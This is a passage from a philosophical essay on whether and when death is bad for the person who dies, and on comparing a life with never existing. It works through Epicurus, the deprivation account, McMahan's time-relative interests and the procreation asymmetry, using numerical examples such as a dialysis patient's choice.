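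Placing the harm in May avoids this problem, but by then she no longer exists or wants anything. Frugé (2022) argues that people can have welfare after they die, and that common beliefs about death and about how to treat the dead make sense only if they can. This view rejects the existence requirement, but its supporters still have to explain how a person's welfare can change when that person no longer exists.

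Duncan Purves proposes that the harm could occupy a combination, or *fusion*, of the period when the patient has her wish and the day of the burial. An academic class that meets on Mondays and Fridays similarly occupies two separate days. Purves argues that both the desire and its object are then present at the time of the harm. Choo replies that the patient's desire is present only during part of that time. If someone enjoys only the first half of a football match, it doesn't follow that she enjoys herself during the two halves taken together. Heathwood also points out that the combination includes a time when the patient doesn't exist, which is hard to reconcile with the existence requirement.

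Choo concludes that satisfying a desire about the past can benefit someone, but satisfying a desire about the future can't if she no longer has the desire when what she wanted happens. Choo describes Helen, who takes up singing at fifty and wants to have sung well as a student. If she did, that seems good for her at fifty, although the singing ended long ago. Concurrentism rules out this benefit because the desire and the singing don't coincide. Choo's view allows it, but also implies that the burial can't harm the patient. Choo acknowledges that not everyone shares these intuitions.

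The date of the harm doesn't matter much when comparing living with dying. The burial subtracts 2 points whether one assigns the harm to February, to May or to her whole life. The total changes only if the burial doesn't harm her at all.

The date of the harm might matter more to her family. In a case of Parfit's, a man has either already had a painful ten-hour operation or will have a painful one-hour operation tomorrow, and it seems reasonable for him to hope he has already had the longer one. If past harms matter less, and the burial harms the patient only while she is alive, perhaps her family can ignore the harm once she is dead. Heathwood doubts that this follows, partly because other people may not have the same reason to discount someone's past suffering. Even if the burial doesn't harm her, her family may have other reasons to scatter the ashes, such as a promise they made to her.

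### Comparing worlds with and without her

The patient's present desires are most useful for comparing worlds in which she is dead. If she dies now, her desires about pain and novels are cancelled whatever her family do with her ashes. Scattering the ashes is therefore 4 points better than burying them, no matter how one counts cancelled desires. Similarly, her daughter's success makes a difference of 16 points, since it would replace a frustrated desire of strength 8 with a satisfied one. Concurrentists can accept these numbers as a measure of what she wants, but not of what is good for her.

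It is harder to compare those worlds with one in which she lives, because death cancels desires that another year of life would satisfy or frustrate. The patient can say directly which world she prefers, and in the earlier attitude grid she rated living at 3 and dying at −8. Her doctors can learn what she wants from these ratings, but adding up her other desires might give a different answer, and neither result necessarily measures her welfare.

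Some people have almost no unconditional desires by which to judge whether their deaths are bad for them. Suppose a man of thirty lives contentedly from day to day. He wants good food and pleasant company for as long as he is alive, but he has no plans and no wishes about what happens after his death. If he dies tonight, his death cancels all his desires without frustrating any. Most people would still think that dying was bad for him, and if they are right, the reason must be the good life he would otherwise have had.

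## Whether death is bad for the person who dies

The Greek philosopher Epicurus taught, around 300 BCE, that death is never bad for the person who dies, because afterwards there is nobody for it to be bad for. On his view, dying tonight would not be bad for the contented man of thirty. If he was right, the dialysis patient's row in the attitude grid is blank after her death because nothing is good or bad for her then, and no number is missing.

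Epicurus's claim is about being dead. Epicureans accept that dying can hurt and that a death can devastate a family. Both sides usually assume there is no afterlife.

### Two arguments from Epicurus

Epicurus wrote that while we exist death has not arrived, and that once it arrives we no longer exist. Cyr, in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, finds two arguments in this remark. One is that death has no subject, meaning nobody whom it could harm:

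1. Something can be bad for a person only if she exists while it is present.
2. A dead person does not exist.
3. So being dead is not bad for the person who has died.

The other is that there is no time at which the harm could occur:

4. Anything that is bad for a person is bad for her at some time.
5. Death is not bad for her before she dies, because it has not happened yet.
6. Death is not bad for her afterwards, because she no longer exists.
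7. So death is not bad for her.

Premise 1 is the existence requirement, which McMahan examines in *Death and the Value of Life* as a step in Epicurus's reasoning. Premise 6 also relies on it. Answering the argument about time does not answer the argument about the subject. Someone who denies premise 4 by holding that death is bad at no particular time would still have to explain how it can be bad for a person who no longer exists.

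Epicurus supported the requirement by claiming that everything good or bad consists in sensation, which the dead lack. Nagel's example of a man whose friends secretly betray him is a counterexample if the betrayal is bad for him. An Epicurean can answer that the man might at least have found out. The philosopher John Martin Fischer therefore adds a guard, White, who would stop the news from ever reaching the man, and the betrayal still seems bad. In *Don’t Fear the Reaper*, Cushing defends Epicurus, suspecting that people who judge the case can't help imagining the man finding out, and suggests that at most the friends wrong him without harming him.

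Even if Cushing is mistaken about that, the betrayed man is alive. Nagel's case of the man with a brain injury is closer to death, since so little of his earlier mind remains. Martha Nussbaum replies that a damaged person still exists, and that this is part of why the case is persuasive. Fischer calls this a stalemate, because an Epicurean can dismiss any example without a death as irrelevant, since the victim is alive, and she already denies the harm in any example with a death. More examples are unlikely to change her mind, so it is more useful to ask what each view implies about people's choices.

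### The deprivation account

Nagel answered Epicurus in 1970 by arguing that death is bad because of the good life it takes away, and not because being dead is unpleasant. Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley developed this *deprivation account* into a calculation:

badness of a death = lifetime welfare without it − lifetime welfare with it

Lifetime welfare is the total good in a life minus the total bad. Any theory of welfare that yields such totals can supply the figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who dies at 25 with a lifetime welfare of 250. Had she lived, she would have had 25 more good years worth another 250, then five years of mostly suffering worth −50. Her total would have been 450, so dying at 25 leaves her 200 worse off.

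The same calculation can show that a death is good for someone. Suppose the dialysis patient is fifty, her years so far have been worth 10 each, and treatment would give her five more. Those years might be worth 8 each, or they might be so painful that they are worth −6 each:

| | Good years on dialysis | Bad years on dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare so far | 500 | 500 |
| Welfare in the next five years | 40 | −30 |
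| Lifetime welfare if she continues | 540 | 470 |
| Lifetime welfare if she dies now | 500 | 500 |
| Badness of dying now | 40 | −30 |

The negative result means that dying now would be better for her by 30.

In *Deprivation and the See-saw of Death*, Wareham compares death with a vaccination, which can benefit people by preventing a painful disease. The benefit is the difference between how their lives go and how they would have gone without it, not a pleasant feeling. Death can be bad in the same way, even if only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, as Epicurus believed.

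### Comparing two lives

Harry Silverstein objected that calling continued life better than death begs the question, because the comparison apparently requires giving being dead a value, and whether it has one is the point in dispute. In Wareham's example, Hansel has enjoyed 70 units of pleasure when he dies and would have enjoyed 30 more. An Epicurean won't agree to assign the years after his death a value of zero and subtract that from 30.

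Feldman's solution is to compare whole lives. Hansel's actual life contains 70 units, and the life he would otherwise have had contains 100. Both totals cover only years in which Hansel is alive. His death deprives him of 30 units, and nobody has to say how well off he is while dead.

Leaving the years after Hansel's death out of the sum gives the same total as treating a blank row as zeros. But the formula does not imply that Hansel has a neutral level of welfare after he dies, so Carlson and Johansson's objections to giving the dead a welfare level do not apply to it.

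The formula assumes that lifetime welfare is a total. If it were an average, five more years at 8 would lower the patient's score from 10 to about 9.8, so she would be better off dead than living through years she enjoyed. Pettigrew's weighted average of selves favoured the shorter life for a similar reason.

### The existence requirement and ordinary choices

An Epicurean could still object that the formula counts goods from years in which Hansel does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a revised formula that excludes them by counting only what happens, in the life he would have had, before the date of his actual death. Both lives then score 70, so by this formula his death is not bad for him.

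The trouble is that dying is not the only thing that changes how long people live. Suppose a woman is choosing between two jobs. In the city she would live another 30 years, worth 20 each. In the country she would live another 40, worth 18 each. If nothing after her actual death can count, the comparison depends on which job she takes:

| | Value of the city life | Value of the country life |
|---|---|---|
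| If she takes the city job and dies after 30 years | 600 | 540 |
| If she takes the country job and dies after 40 years | 600 | 720 |

Each job is better for her if she takes it, so she can't tell which is better until she knows which she will take. The philosopher who could move to Oxford or become a fiddler has the same problem. She would also need to know the date of her death. Almost any decision, including what to eat and when to cross the road, can affect that date, so the revised formula would make nearly all planning for one's own good unreliable. That is awkward for followers of Epicurus, because his philosophy is largely advice on how to live pleasantly.

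An Epicurean could avoid it by judging each possible life over its full length when she makes decisions, and applying the existence requirement only to the question of what counts as a harm. She would then agree that the country life contains more good for her, and that the dialysis patient's longer life contains more good for the patient if its extra years are good. She would rank the patient's options as Nagel would, and disagree with him only about whether to call the patient's death a harm, which the patient doesn't need to settle in order to choose.

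### When death is bad for her

If death is bad for a person, premise 4 implies that it is bad for her at some time. Philosophers have proposed several answers, and one of them rejects the premise:

| When death is bad for her | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Always (Feldman, on one reading) | It may always be true that her death is bad for her, but she does not suffer the loss at all times. |
| Afterwards, in the years she would have enjoyed (Feit, Bradley) | She can't have good or bad experiences then, or any other kind of welfare. |
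| At the moment she dies (Lamont) | If death is instantaneous, she has hardly any time in which to be worse off. |
| Beforehand, while she has plans that death will frustrate (an extension of Pitcher's view) | It leaves out pleasures that she never planned or wanted. |
| At a time with no sharp limits (Nagel) | It is still unclear whether that time is before or after her death. |
| At no time | Most other harms do seem to have a date. |

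Placing the harm after death fits how people talk. Ten years later, the patient's daughter might say at her own wedding that her mother is missing it. But a shoe also lacks pleasure at the wedding, and Feit and Bradley have to explain why this lack makes the mother worse off when nobody thinks it makes the shoe worse off. They also have to assign the dead mother a welfare level to compare her with the woman she would have been if she had lived. Comparing whole lives avoids this requirement.

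Dating the harm to her lifetime at least places it at a time when she exists. But this approach fails for the man of thirty, because he has no plans that death would frustrate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the deprivation account doesn't have to say when death is bad for the person who dies. A week in a coma makes someone's life worse by making that week worse, whereas death makes her life worse by shortening it, without lowering her welfare at any time while she is alive. This seems to be the best answer. It requires rejecting premise 4 and makes death unlike most misfortunes, but it isn't surprising that the difference between two lifetime totals has no date, since it isn't an event.

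### The time before birth

Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, observed that nobody minds the ages that passed before they were born. People do not exist before birth or after death. If the two periods are alike, it is irrational to mind one and not the other. The deprivation account seems especially vulnerable to this argument, because someone could say that a late birth deprives people of life just as death does.

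Feldman was prepared to accept that a late birth can be bad for someone. Nagel first replied that nobody could have been born much earlier, since a child conceived at another time would have been someone else. But Fischer pointed out that a clinic could have thawed the same frozen fertilised egg years sooner. Frederik Kaufman then suggested that the person who matters is a psychological one, with particular memories and a particular character, who could not have existed earlier. Cyr doubts this, because a poor education can be bad for a child even if a good one would have given her a very different character.

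Anthony Brueckner and Fischer imagine a patient who wakes up in hospital and learns that she is testing a drug, which gives an hour of intense pleasure and then erases the memory of it. She either took it yesterday or will take it tomorrow, and she hopes it is tomorrow. Brueckner and Fischer argue that it is rational to care about future pleasures and be indifferent to past ones, so death takes away something worth caring about and a late birth does not. Feldman (2011), in *Brueckner and Fischer On the Evil of Death*, argues that their principle has several possible meanings, none of which explains why death is bad for us if a late birth is not. The principle also concerns what people have reason to care about, which may not be the same as what is good for them.

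Harman (2011), in *Fischer and Lamenting Nonexistence*, gives the simpler reply that being born earlier does not usually mean living longer. If a woman had been born ten years earlier, dying on the same day would be a strange coincidence. Most people want to die later because they want a longer life. An earlier birth would instead give them a different life, with different friends and probably different children. Harman thinks a mother can reasonably prefer the life that contains her actual child, even if the other would have been longer and better.

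The point about length is more useful to the deprivation account because it concerns how much welfare the woman would have had, not only what she prefers. It allows for exceptions. If an earthquake kills a man at twenty, and would still have killed him if he had been born ten years earlier, his late birth may have deprived him of ten good years. That doesn't seem absurd, though it would be odd for him to dwell on it. In any case, Lucretius's argument doesn't affect the dialysis patient's choice, since she was born on the same day whichever option she takes.

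### Choosing the alternative future

The formula requires a judgment about what would have happened without the death. Wareham imagines Gretel, a twenty-year-old whom a bus kills instantly. A common rule is to compare her actual life with the most similar life in which that death did not occur. But in that life she might die of the same injuries a second later, in which case the rule implies that her death deprived her of only one second of life.

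According to McMahan, when people choose an alternative to compare a death with, they usually imagine that the cause of death never occurred, that the person's earlier life was the same, and that she had the best future realistically open to her. Wareham objects that this describes a habit without justifying it, and proposes describing the event more fully instead. In the case of Gretel, the event is her being hit and killed by a bus, and without that whole event she walks home.

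Suppose an autopsy reveals that Gretel had an aneurysm, a weak blood vessel that would have killed her within a week. The formula implies that the accident deprived her of only that week, yet her death seems far worse. Wareham answers that people are asking two questions. The accident did deprive her of only a week, but dying young deprived her of decades, compared with a life in which neither the bus nor the aneurysm killed her. The narrower question about the accident can still matter. If the same bus also hit Pierre, who has no aneurysm, and doctors could save only one of them, Pierre would have more to lose.

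Missing out on a better alternative is also not always bad for a person. Rubio (2021), in *Death's Shadow Lightened*, adapts a case from Kai Draper in which an airline passenger, Alice, gets an ordinary snack but no magic lamp with a genie in it. Her life would have gone far better with the lamp, but nothing bad has happened to her. Draper would count a loss as bad only if the person could reasonably have expected the good. Wareham thinks a restriction based on likelihood excludes too much, because pilots in the Battle of Britain were very likely to die and their deaths still harmed them.

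Someone making a decision has an easier task than someone judging a past death, because the alternatives are the options she has. The dialysis patient can compare stopping with continuing, weighting each possible result of continuing by its probability. If she has a 10% chance of a transplant that would add 200 to her lifetime welfare, and would otherwise have five years worth 40, continuing adds 56 on average. If no donor can be found, she leaves the transplant out of the comparison. The possibility of a transplant counts in favour of living here, and only to the extent that she might get one, whereas on the regret test a transplant she could not get made death look better.

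### Discounting by psychological connection

On the deprivation account, death is usually worse the earlier it comes. A newborn loses more years than a woman of 25, and a fetus loses slightly more still. Many people do not think the earliest deaths are the worst, and McMahan explains in *It Might Have Been!* why they might be right.

McMahan agrees with Parfit that psychological ties, not strictly identity, give people reason to care about their own futures. These ties include memory and continuing character, beliefs and values, and McMahan adds that they must rest on the continuity of the same brain. Such ties come in degrees, so on McMahan's *time-relative interest account*, the strength of someone's present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how closely she is connected to the self who would receive it. How bad her death is depends on the same two things.

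McMahan gives no numbers, but the simplest version multiplies the two. Suppose every year of life is worth 10, and use one average connection for all the years a person would lose:

| | Newborn | Woman of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lost | 80 | 55 |
| Welfare lost | 800 | 550 |
| Connection to the future self | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Loss after discounting | 40 | 440 |

The plain formula makes the newborn's death worse than the woman's, by 800 to 550, but McMahan's account reverses the order, with 40 for the newborn and 440 for the woman. *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) explains that an early embryo has no psychology to connect it with any later person, so its death does it no harm, while a newborn has slight connections and suffers a slight harm. McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* defends the claim that death is generally worse for a young adult than for a newborn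 against two objections by Tim Campbell.

One worry is that the account permits too much. If a fetus has almost no interest in its future, injuring it before birth seems as minor as ending its life, but most people think such an injury is seriously wrong. McMahan answers that an injured fetus usually grows into a person with strong interests, which the injury then frustrates, whereas those interests never exist if the fetus dies.

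This reply makes sense, but it means that one cannot rank outcomes by how bad the death is in each. Suppose a boy could die at birth or at thirty, and would otherwise live to eighty. Dying at birth would be a loss of 40. Dying at thirty would take away fifty years worth 500, which a connection of 0.8 reduces to a loss of 400. Choosing the smaller loss would deny him thirty good years. Comparing the total value of each life, 0 and 300, gives the sensible answer that dying at thirty is better. McMahan's account measures how bad a death is for someone as she is when she dies, not how good her life was.

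Discounting by connection is more helpful when a person's values would change. Suppose the campaigner for prisoners' rights has a fatal disease, and the only cure is the drug that would make her a contented gardener for thirty years. If each of those years is worth 9, she loses 270 by refusing the cure on the plain formula. With a connection of 0.1, she loses only 27. This would explain why she might see the cure as not much better than dying, without denying that the gardener would be happy or that the campaigner and the gardener would be the same person.

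McMahan doubts that suffering should get the same discount. Suppose someone spends forty hours reconfiguring a woman's brain, replacing all her memories, values and character traits while she remains conscious, and then tortures her. It seems rational for her to dread the torture beforehand, even though almost none of her psychology will be left. So if the cure would leave the gardener in constant pain, the campaigner might have a strong reason to refuse it, even if the gardener's pleasures give her only a weak reason to accept.

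### Recent defences of Epicurus

Cushing admits that the Epicurean view has strange consequences. It seems to make attempted murder worse for the victim than successful murder, since only the survivor suffers afterwards. Cushing answers that a murderer can wrong the victim without harming her. This may explain why murder is wrong, but it doesn't help a patient who is deciding whether to stop dialysis, because nobody wrongs her if she chooses to die.

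Cushing also objects that the deprivation account implies that people are worse off in the actual world because other versions of them lead wonderful lives in merely possible worlds. But those lives do not have to affect anyone, because they are just a way of describing what would have happened. People rely on the same kind of description when they say that a vaccination was good for a child who never became ill.

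Rubio objects that deprivation is too ordinary to explain why people treat death as one of the worst things that can happen. Going to an exhibition can mean missing a concert, and on the deprivation account death is a loss of the same kind. Rubio compares an epidemic that kills the entire population of a remote village, whom nobody outside will miss, with cases in which a group of gamblers narrowly fail to win a fortune, a bad investment slightly reduces many people's pensions, and an attack on a dating website prevents many happy relationships. Even if the total welfare lost is the same in every case, the epidemic seems far worse. Rubio concludes that deprivation cannot be the special harm people take death to be, and that no other explanation of such a harm works either.

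The comparison is imperfect because each pensioner loses a little while each villager loses everything they had left, so people may be reacting to how the losses are distributed as well as to the deaths. Rubio also cites psychology research showing that people resist trading lives against other goods. Their resistance might reveal something important about death, or they might only be refusing to weigh the two. Either way, Rubio's argument is mainly about how much people should fear death. The dialysis patient can accept that dying is an ordinary missed opportunity and still ask whether the years she would miss are worth having.

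Voorhoeve (2018), in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, accepts the deprivation account but combines it with Epicurus's view of the good life. For Epicurus, the greatest pleasure is freedom from bodily pain and mental distress. On Voorhoeve's version of this view, someone wise enough to reach that state has a complete life, which more time in the same state would not improve. Her life as a whole is therefore equally good whether she dies then or later, so she loses nothing by dying.

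Reaching that state requires unusual control over one's desires. In the ancient world, a twenty-year-old had roughly an 8% chance of dying within five years, so anyone who strongly wanted a long life had good reason to be anxious. Epicurus recommended needing tomorrow as little as possible. A few people may have managed this, but even for them it is hard to believe that thirty more happy years would add nothing. For everyone else, including a patient who wants to finish her village history, Voorhoeve's argument does not make death any less bad than the deprivation account implies.

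An Epicurean who counted only pain as bad, and nothing as good, would reach the much worse conclusion that people should end their lives as quickly and painlessly as they can, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes. Minimising regret favoured death for the same reason.

### Completing the attitude grid

The deprivation account lets an evaluator score a death without needing anyone's opinion afterwards. The evaluator needs only a score for the years in which the person is alive, which any of the three accounts of a person's good can provide. If the dialysis patient would rate each of five more years at 3 while living them, continuing dialysis adds 15 to her lifetime total and stopping adds nothing, so dying now is worse for her by 15. If she would rate each year at −2, dying now is better for her by 10. The calculation does not use her present rating of death, which is −8.

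This helps the fully informed adviser most. She can forecast the years the patient would miss, whereas being dead gave her nothing to forecast. If she recommends death, one can ask whether those years would be bad for the patient or only seem poor compared with the adviser's own.

The formula for how bad a death is cannot correct a wrong score for the years themselves. Bykvist's regret formula gave the patient's life on dialysis −3 because she wished for a transplant. With five years at −3, death comes out better for her by 15, even though she likes her life. The formula for death also does not settle whose values should be used to score the gardener's years, and it has only one life to evaluate if the alternative is never having existed.

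The calculation also needs scores with a meaningful zero. A year should score zero only if living it makes the patient's life neither better nor worse, and a person can rank her years from best to worst without knowing where that point lies. If the patient's scores are all 4 points too high, the five years she scored at 3 should each score −1, and dying now would be a gain of 5 rather than a loss of 15.

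## Comparing a life with never having existed

The deprivation account compares a shorter life with a longer one, but a couple deciding whether to have a daughter have only one life to evaluate. Suppose she would live to eighty with a lifetime welfare of 500. If she died at twenty instead, her parents could compare 500 with her total welfare over those twenty years. If they never conceive her, there is no second total to compare with 500, because nobody exists to have one.

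*Comparativism* is the view that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. *Non-comparativism* denies this. The dispute is about lives of a certain quality, such as a happy life or a life of constant pain, not about whether existence is valuable in itself.

Both sides can agree that a happy life would be good for the daughter. In *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, Bykvist distinguishes *absolute* benefits, which are good for a person, from *comparative* benefits, which are better for her than some alternative. A dying cancer patient whose treatment eases her pain without ending it gets only a comparative benefit, because her condition is still bad. The couple would give their daughter an absolute benefit by having her and making her life happy. The question is whether they would also give her a comparative benefit.

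### The argument from absurdity

Parfit and the philosopher John Broome argue that living could not be better for the daughter than never having lived. If it were, never having lived would have been worse for her, but then, in Broome's words, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) point out in *The Value of Existence* that the same reasoning applies to terrible lives. It would imply that never existing could not have been better for a child who suffers from birth to death, which is harder to accept.

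Bykvist makes the assumptions behind the argument explicit. It relies on two conditions:

- *Converse*: one outcome is better for a person than another if and only if the other is worse for her.
- *Accessibility*: if one outcome is better or worse for a person than another, this would still be true if that outcome came about.

Bykvist also assumes that a person has no properties and stands in no relations in a world where she doesn't exist. The argument then goes as follows:

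1. Suppose that a happy life is better for the daughter than never existing.
2. By Converse, never existing is worse for her than that life.
3. By Accessibility, never existing would still be worse for her if she never existed.
4. But if she never existed, nothing could be worse for her.
5. So a happy life is not better for her than never existing.

The philosopher Jesper Ryberg rejects Converse, which lets him say that existing is better for a happy person without saying that never existing is worse for that person. Bykvist thinks this is as desperate as denying that if A is taller than B, then B is shorter than A.

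Accessibility is easier to doubt. It fails for preferences, since the daughter may prefer her life to never having existed but would have no such preference if she had never existed. Bykvist accepts this but thinks benefits are different, because a comparative benefit is a gain, so things must have been worse for the person without it.

Johansson (2010), in *Being and Betterness*, reports that Bykvist intended Accessibility only for cases where each outcome is the closest alternative to the other. This may not be true of existing and never existing. Suppose the daughter is happy, and the closest world without her is one where her parents decided against children. If that world were actual, the closest world with her in it might be one where her life is very different.

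### Whether never existing counts as zero

A comparativist could reject step 4 by giving never existing a value of zero. The daughter's happy life would then be better for her than never existing by 500. *On the value of coming into existence* (Holtug 2001) defends comparativism. Holtug's argument for the zero, which Bykvist quotes, is that nothing good or bad befalls someone who never exists, so her non-existence has the same zero value as a life in which nothing good or bad happens. Feit's argument about the dead is similar.

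Broome objects that having no value is different from having zero value, much as Carlson and Johansson object to Feit. Logic has no temperature, but that doesn't mean it has a temperature of zero and is colder than the ocean. Holtug replies that a thing must have certain properties to have a temperature of zero, but can have zero value just by lacking certain properties.

Bykvist agrees with Broome but sees a more basic problem. The phrase "someone who never exists" wrongly suggests a person who lacks good and bad things. There is no such person, so there is nobody for whom anything could be neutral.

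Holtug's supporters could define "neutral for her" as neither good nor bad for her, which would be true of everything if she never existed. But the number 6 would then be neutral for everyone, since a number can't be good or bad for people. Your toothache would be neutral for a sister your parents never had, and therefore better for her than for you. An egalitarian would have to count all the people who never exist as having zero welfare, so perfect equality would require reducing everyone else's welfare to zero.

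Melinda Roberts argues differently for assigning zero welfare to a person who never exists. If a woman called Nora never exists, she has no properties, and Roberts thinks this empty set of properties adds up to zero welfare. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that having zero welfare is itself a property, so Nora can't have it if she has none. This makes it hard to defend zero as her level of welfare, but a comparativist may be able to do without it.

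### Comparisons that hold only if she exists

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz agree that nothing would be better or worse for the daughter if she never existed, but they think that if she does exist, her life can be better for her than never existing. On their view, "better for" relates two outcomes and a person. The person has to exist for the comparison to hold, but only one of the outcomes has to come about, because outcomes, unlike the person, are abstract.

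If the daughter exists, Converse implies that never existing *is* worse for her, but it does not follow that it *would have been* worse for her if she had never existed, because the comparison requires a person and there would be none. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz therefore keep Accessibility for cases where the person exists in both outcomes and reject it where she exists in only one. They note that Parfit came close to this view. He saw no problem in referring to an existing person when describing a world without her.

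Arrhenius and Rabinowicz discuss a drawback of this solution in an earlier version of the paper, *Better to be than not to be?* When a man says that his medicine lowers his blood pressure, he implies something about what his blood pressure would be without it. The philosopher Johan Brännmark finds it worrying if "better for her" carries no similar implication. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that they are departing from ordinary usage, but think the solution is worth it. People are used to comparing outcomes that both contain the person, so they expect the implication to hold in every comparison.

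They must also explain what makes the daughter's life better for her, if not a higher level of welfare.

### The guardian angel

They answer by imagining a guardian angel who cares only about the daughter. One outcome is better for her than another if and only if the angel would prefer it for her sake. If she exists in both outcomes, the angel prefers the one in which her welfare is higher. The angel would also prefer her having a happy life to her never existing, and her never existing to her having a miserable life.

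Arrhenius and Rabinowicz allow that the angel may only be a way to work out what is better for someone. They also suggest a more ambitious reading, in which the angel stands for what people *ought* to prefer for the daughter's sake. This reading may be circular, since preferring something for her sake may just mean preferring what is better for her. Shemmer found appeals to a benevolent adviser circular in the same way. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that even a circular definition can show how two ideas are connected.

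The angel also can't say how good the daughter's life would be. To know whether her welfare would be positive or negative, the angel needs a theory of welfare.

Rabinowicz had suggested the guardian angel years earlier, and Bykvist accepts that the angel would prefer a miserable person never to have existed. But Bykvist explains this preference without saying the person would have been better off. The angel wants to prevent bad things from happening to her, and sometimes the only way is for her never to exist. Never existing then has *preventive value*, like a vaccine, which is good because of the illness it prevents.

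One outcome is preventively better than another if it prevents something bad that the other allows, or allows something good that the other prevents. This explains why a person in constant agony can sensibly wish she had never been born. Bykvist denies that never existing would have benefited her, since a benefit must be something a person can enjoy. A child who never exists can't enjoy having avoided a miserable life in the way a vaccinated child can enjoy being healthy.

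Both sides deny that the miserable person would have been better off if she had never existed, and both think that an angel who cared about her would prefer that she never exist. A couple who learn that their child would live in agony could rely on either view. But preventive value doesn't explain why they should treat happiness differently from misery. By Bykvist's definition, never existing is preventively worse than a happy life, because it prevents good things.

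### Possible lives and possible people

Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, object that the metaphysical argument against comparativism would also imply that no world is better than any other for anyone. The argument assumes that a comparison between two worlds can't depend on which world is actual. Suppose that living in the city would be better for Anna than living in the country. On that assumption, the city must also be better for her in a world where she never exists. But the argument also holds that nothing is better for her in that world. It therefore implies that the city isn't better for Anna, even though she exists in both of the worlds being compared.

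The final version of the chapter, *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence* (2022), notes that rejecting the assumption means accepting that such comparisons are contingent, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz do. The objection may not apply to Bykvist's argument, since Accessibility concerns only what would be true if one of the two compared outcomes came about. It doesn't require the comparison between city and country to hold in a third possible world without Anna.

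Greaves and Cusbert suggest that "better for Anna" compares two possible lives, or ways things might go for her. The comparison can hold even if Anna never exists, because she is not one of the things compared. Similarly, an architect can say which of two planned towers is taller even if nobody builds either. Greaves and Cusbert point out that this analysis neither requires comparativism nor rules it out.

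In *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, Pummer describes how a comparativist could develop the idea by treating never existing as a "null life" that is worse than a good one. But calling non-existence a life doesn't show where it ranks. Someone who doubts that never existing has zero value could equally doubt that a null life does.

In *Glad to be alive*, Piller (2023) accepts that never existing is not good, bad or neutral for anyone, but argues that something that meets a standard meets it better than something that doesn't, even if the second thing is of a kind that couldn't meet it. A happy life meets the standard of being good for the daughter and never existing does not, so the happy life is better for her. By the same reasoning, a hot bath meets the standard of being hot better than logic does, which sounds odd but may not be false.

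A bolder response is that the daughter would be there in some sense even if her parents never had her. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, hold that a good life is better for a person than never existing and that never existing would be worse for him. According to Nebel, in a paper on the value of existence, they explain this by saying that someone who never lived would have been a merely possible person. Pummer is attracted to a similar view. On this view, step 4 of Bykvist's argument is false because there is someone for whom things could be worse.

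In *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, Bykvist and Campbell (2020) use the case of Tommy, a child whose painful condition makes his life utterly miserable, to object. They ask whether the merely possible being would have been Tommy if Tommy had never lived. If so, a flesh-and-blood boy could have been something with no location or causal powers, and they doubt that anything could differ so fundamentally between possible worlds. If the being would not have been Tommy, facts about it tell us nothing about him. They also see no reason to think that anything can be good or bad for a being without a mind or a body.

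### When an act's rightness depends on doing it

On Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view, a miserable life is worse for a child than never existing only if the child exists. Bykvist shows that this view creates a problem when combined with two ordinary moral principles: other things being equal, an act is wrong if its outcome is worse for someone than the alternative and better for nobody, and an act is not wrong if its outcome is worse for nobody.

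Suppose that a couple can have a son who would be miserable, and that the choice affects no one else. Bykvist's table, adapted to their choice, looks like this:

| | World 1: they have him | World 2: they do not |
|---|---|---|
| The son | Exists and is miserable | Never exists |
| Is existing worse for him than never existing? | Yes | No, since there is nobody for it to be worse for |
| Is having him wrong? | Yes | No |

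Having the child is wrong if the parents do so and not wrong if they don't. They would have to predict their choice before they could evaluate it, like the philosopher choosing between Oxford and Sweden under actualism about preferences.

Bykvist adds a case in which a couple's only options are to have one miserable child or another. Whichever child they have, existing is worse for that child and better for nobody, so they act wrongly. Having the other child would then have been permissible, but if they had done that, they would have acted wrongly too.

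Johansson suggests that a different judgment should stay fixed, namely whether the act *would be* wrong if someone performed it. In both columns of the table, having the son would be wrong if the couple did it. This removes the difficulty in the table, but not in the choice between two miserable children, since having either would be wrong if the couple did it.

Another repair, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz adapt from Holtug, is to count everyone who would exist in either outcome. Each child's misery then counts whichever child the couple have, and if the two lives would be equally bad, neither choice is worse. Bykvist replies that one could reach the same verdicts more simply by adding up what is good and bad in each life, so the couple don't need comparativism to see why they should not have the miserable son.

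### Creating happy and miserable people

Many people think that a couple have a strong reason not to have a child who would be miserable, but no reason to have a child merely because the child would be happy. Philosophers call this the *procreation asymmetry*. Neither standard view explains it easily. If a happy life is better for a child than never existing, that seems to be a reason to have the child. If no life can be better or worse than never existing, it is unclear why having the miserable child would wrong the child.

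Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use a case called Future Bliss or Hell to show a problem for non-comparativism, the view that existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing. People alive today can bring about a future generation with excellent lives or a different generation of the same size with hellish lives, and their own welfare will be the same either way. According to the *person-affecting restriction*, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. If non-comparativism is also true, neither future is better for anyone, so the hellish future is no worse than the blissful one, which is surely false.

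In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit discusses a related principle, the Narrow Telic Principle, according to which it could not be in itself better if more people with worthwhile lives existed. This fits the asymmetry's claim about happy lives. But Future Bliss or Hell suggests that a principle about what is better or worse for particular people can explain the claim about miserable lives only if misery can be worse for a person than never existing.

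Most non-comparativists give up the restriction instead. Bykvist and Campbell say that there is a reason to do an act if it would result in someone having a good life, whether or not that life is better for her than never existing. The philosopher Ingmar Persson objects that the reason would disappear if the couple didn't act on it, since nobody would then have missed out. Bykvist and Campbell answer that the reason depends on what would happen if the couple acted, which is the same whether or not they do.

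This reply explains why hell is worse than bliss, but it also gives the couple a reason to have a happy child. A defender of the asymmetry would have to add that good lives provide weaker reasons than bad ones, or none. Bykvist allows for a more modest difference, in which benefits to people who will exist anyway matter more than the benefit of a good life to someone new. This might explain why a couple should put their existing children first, but not why a new child's happiness should count for nothing.

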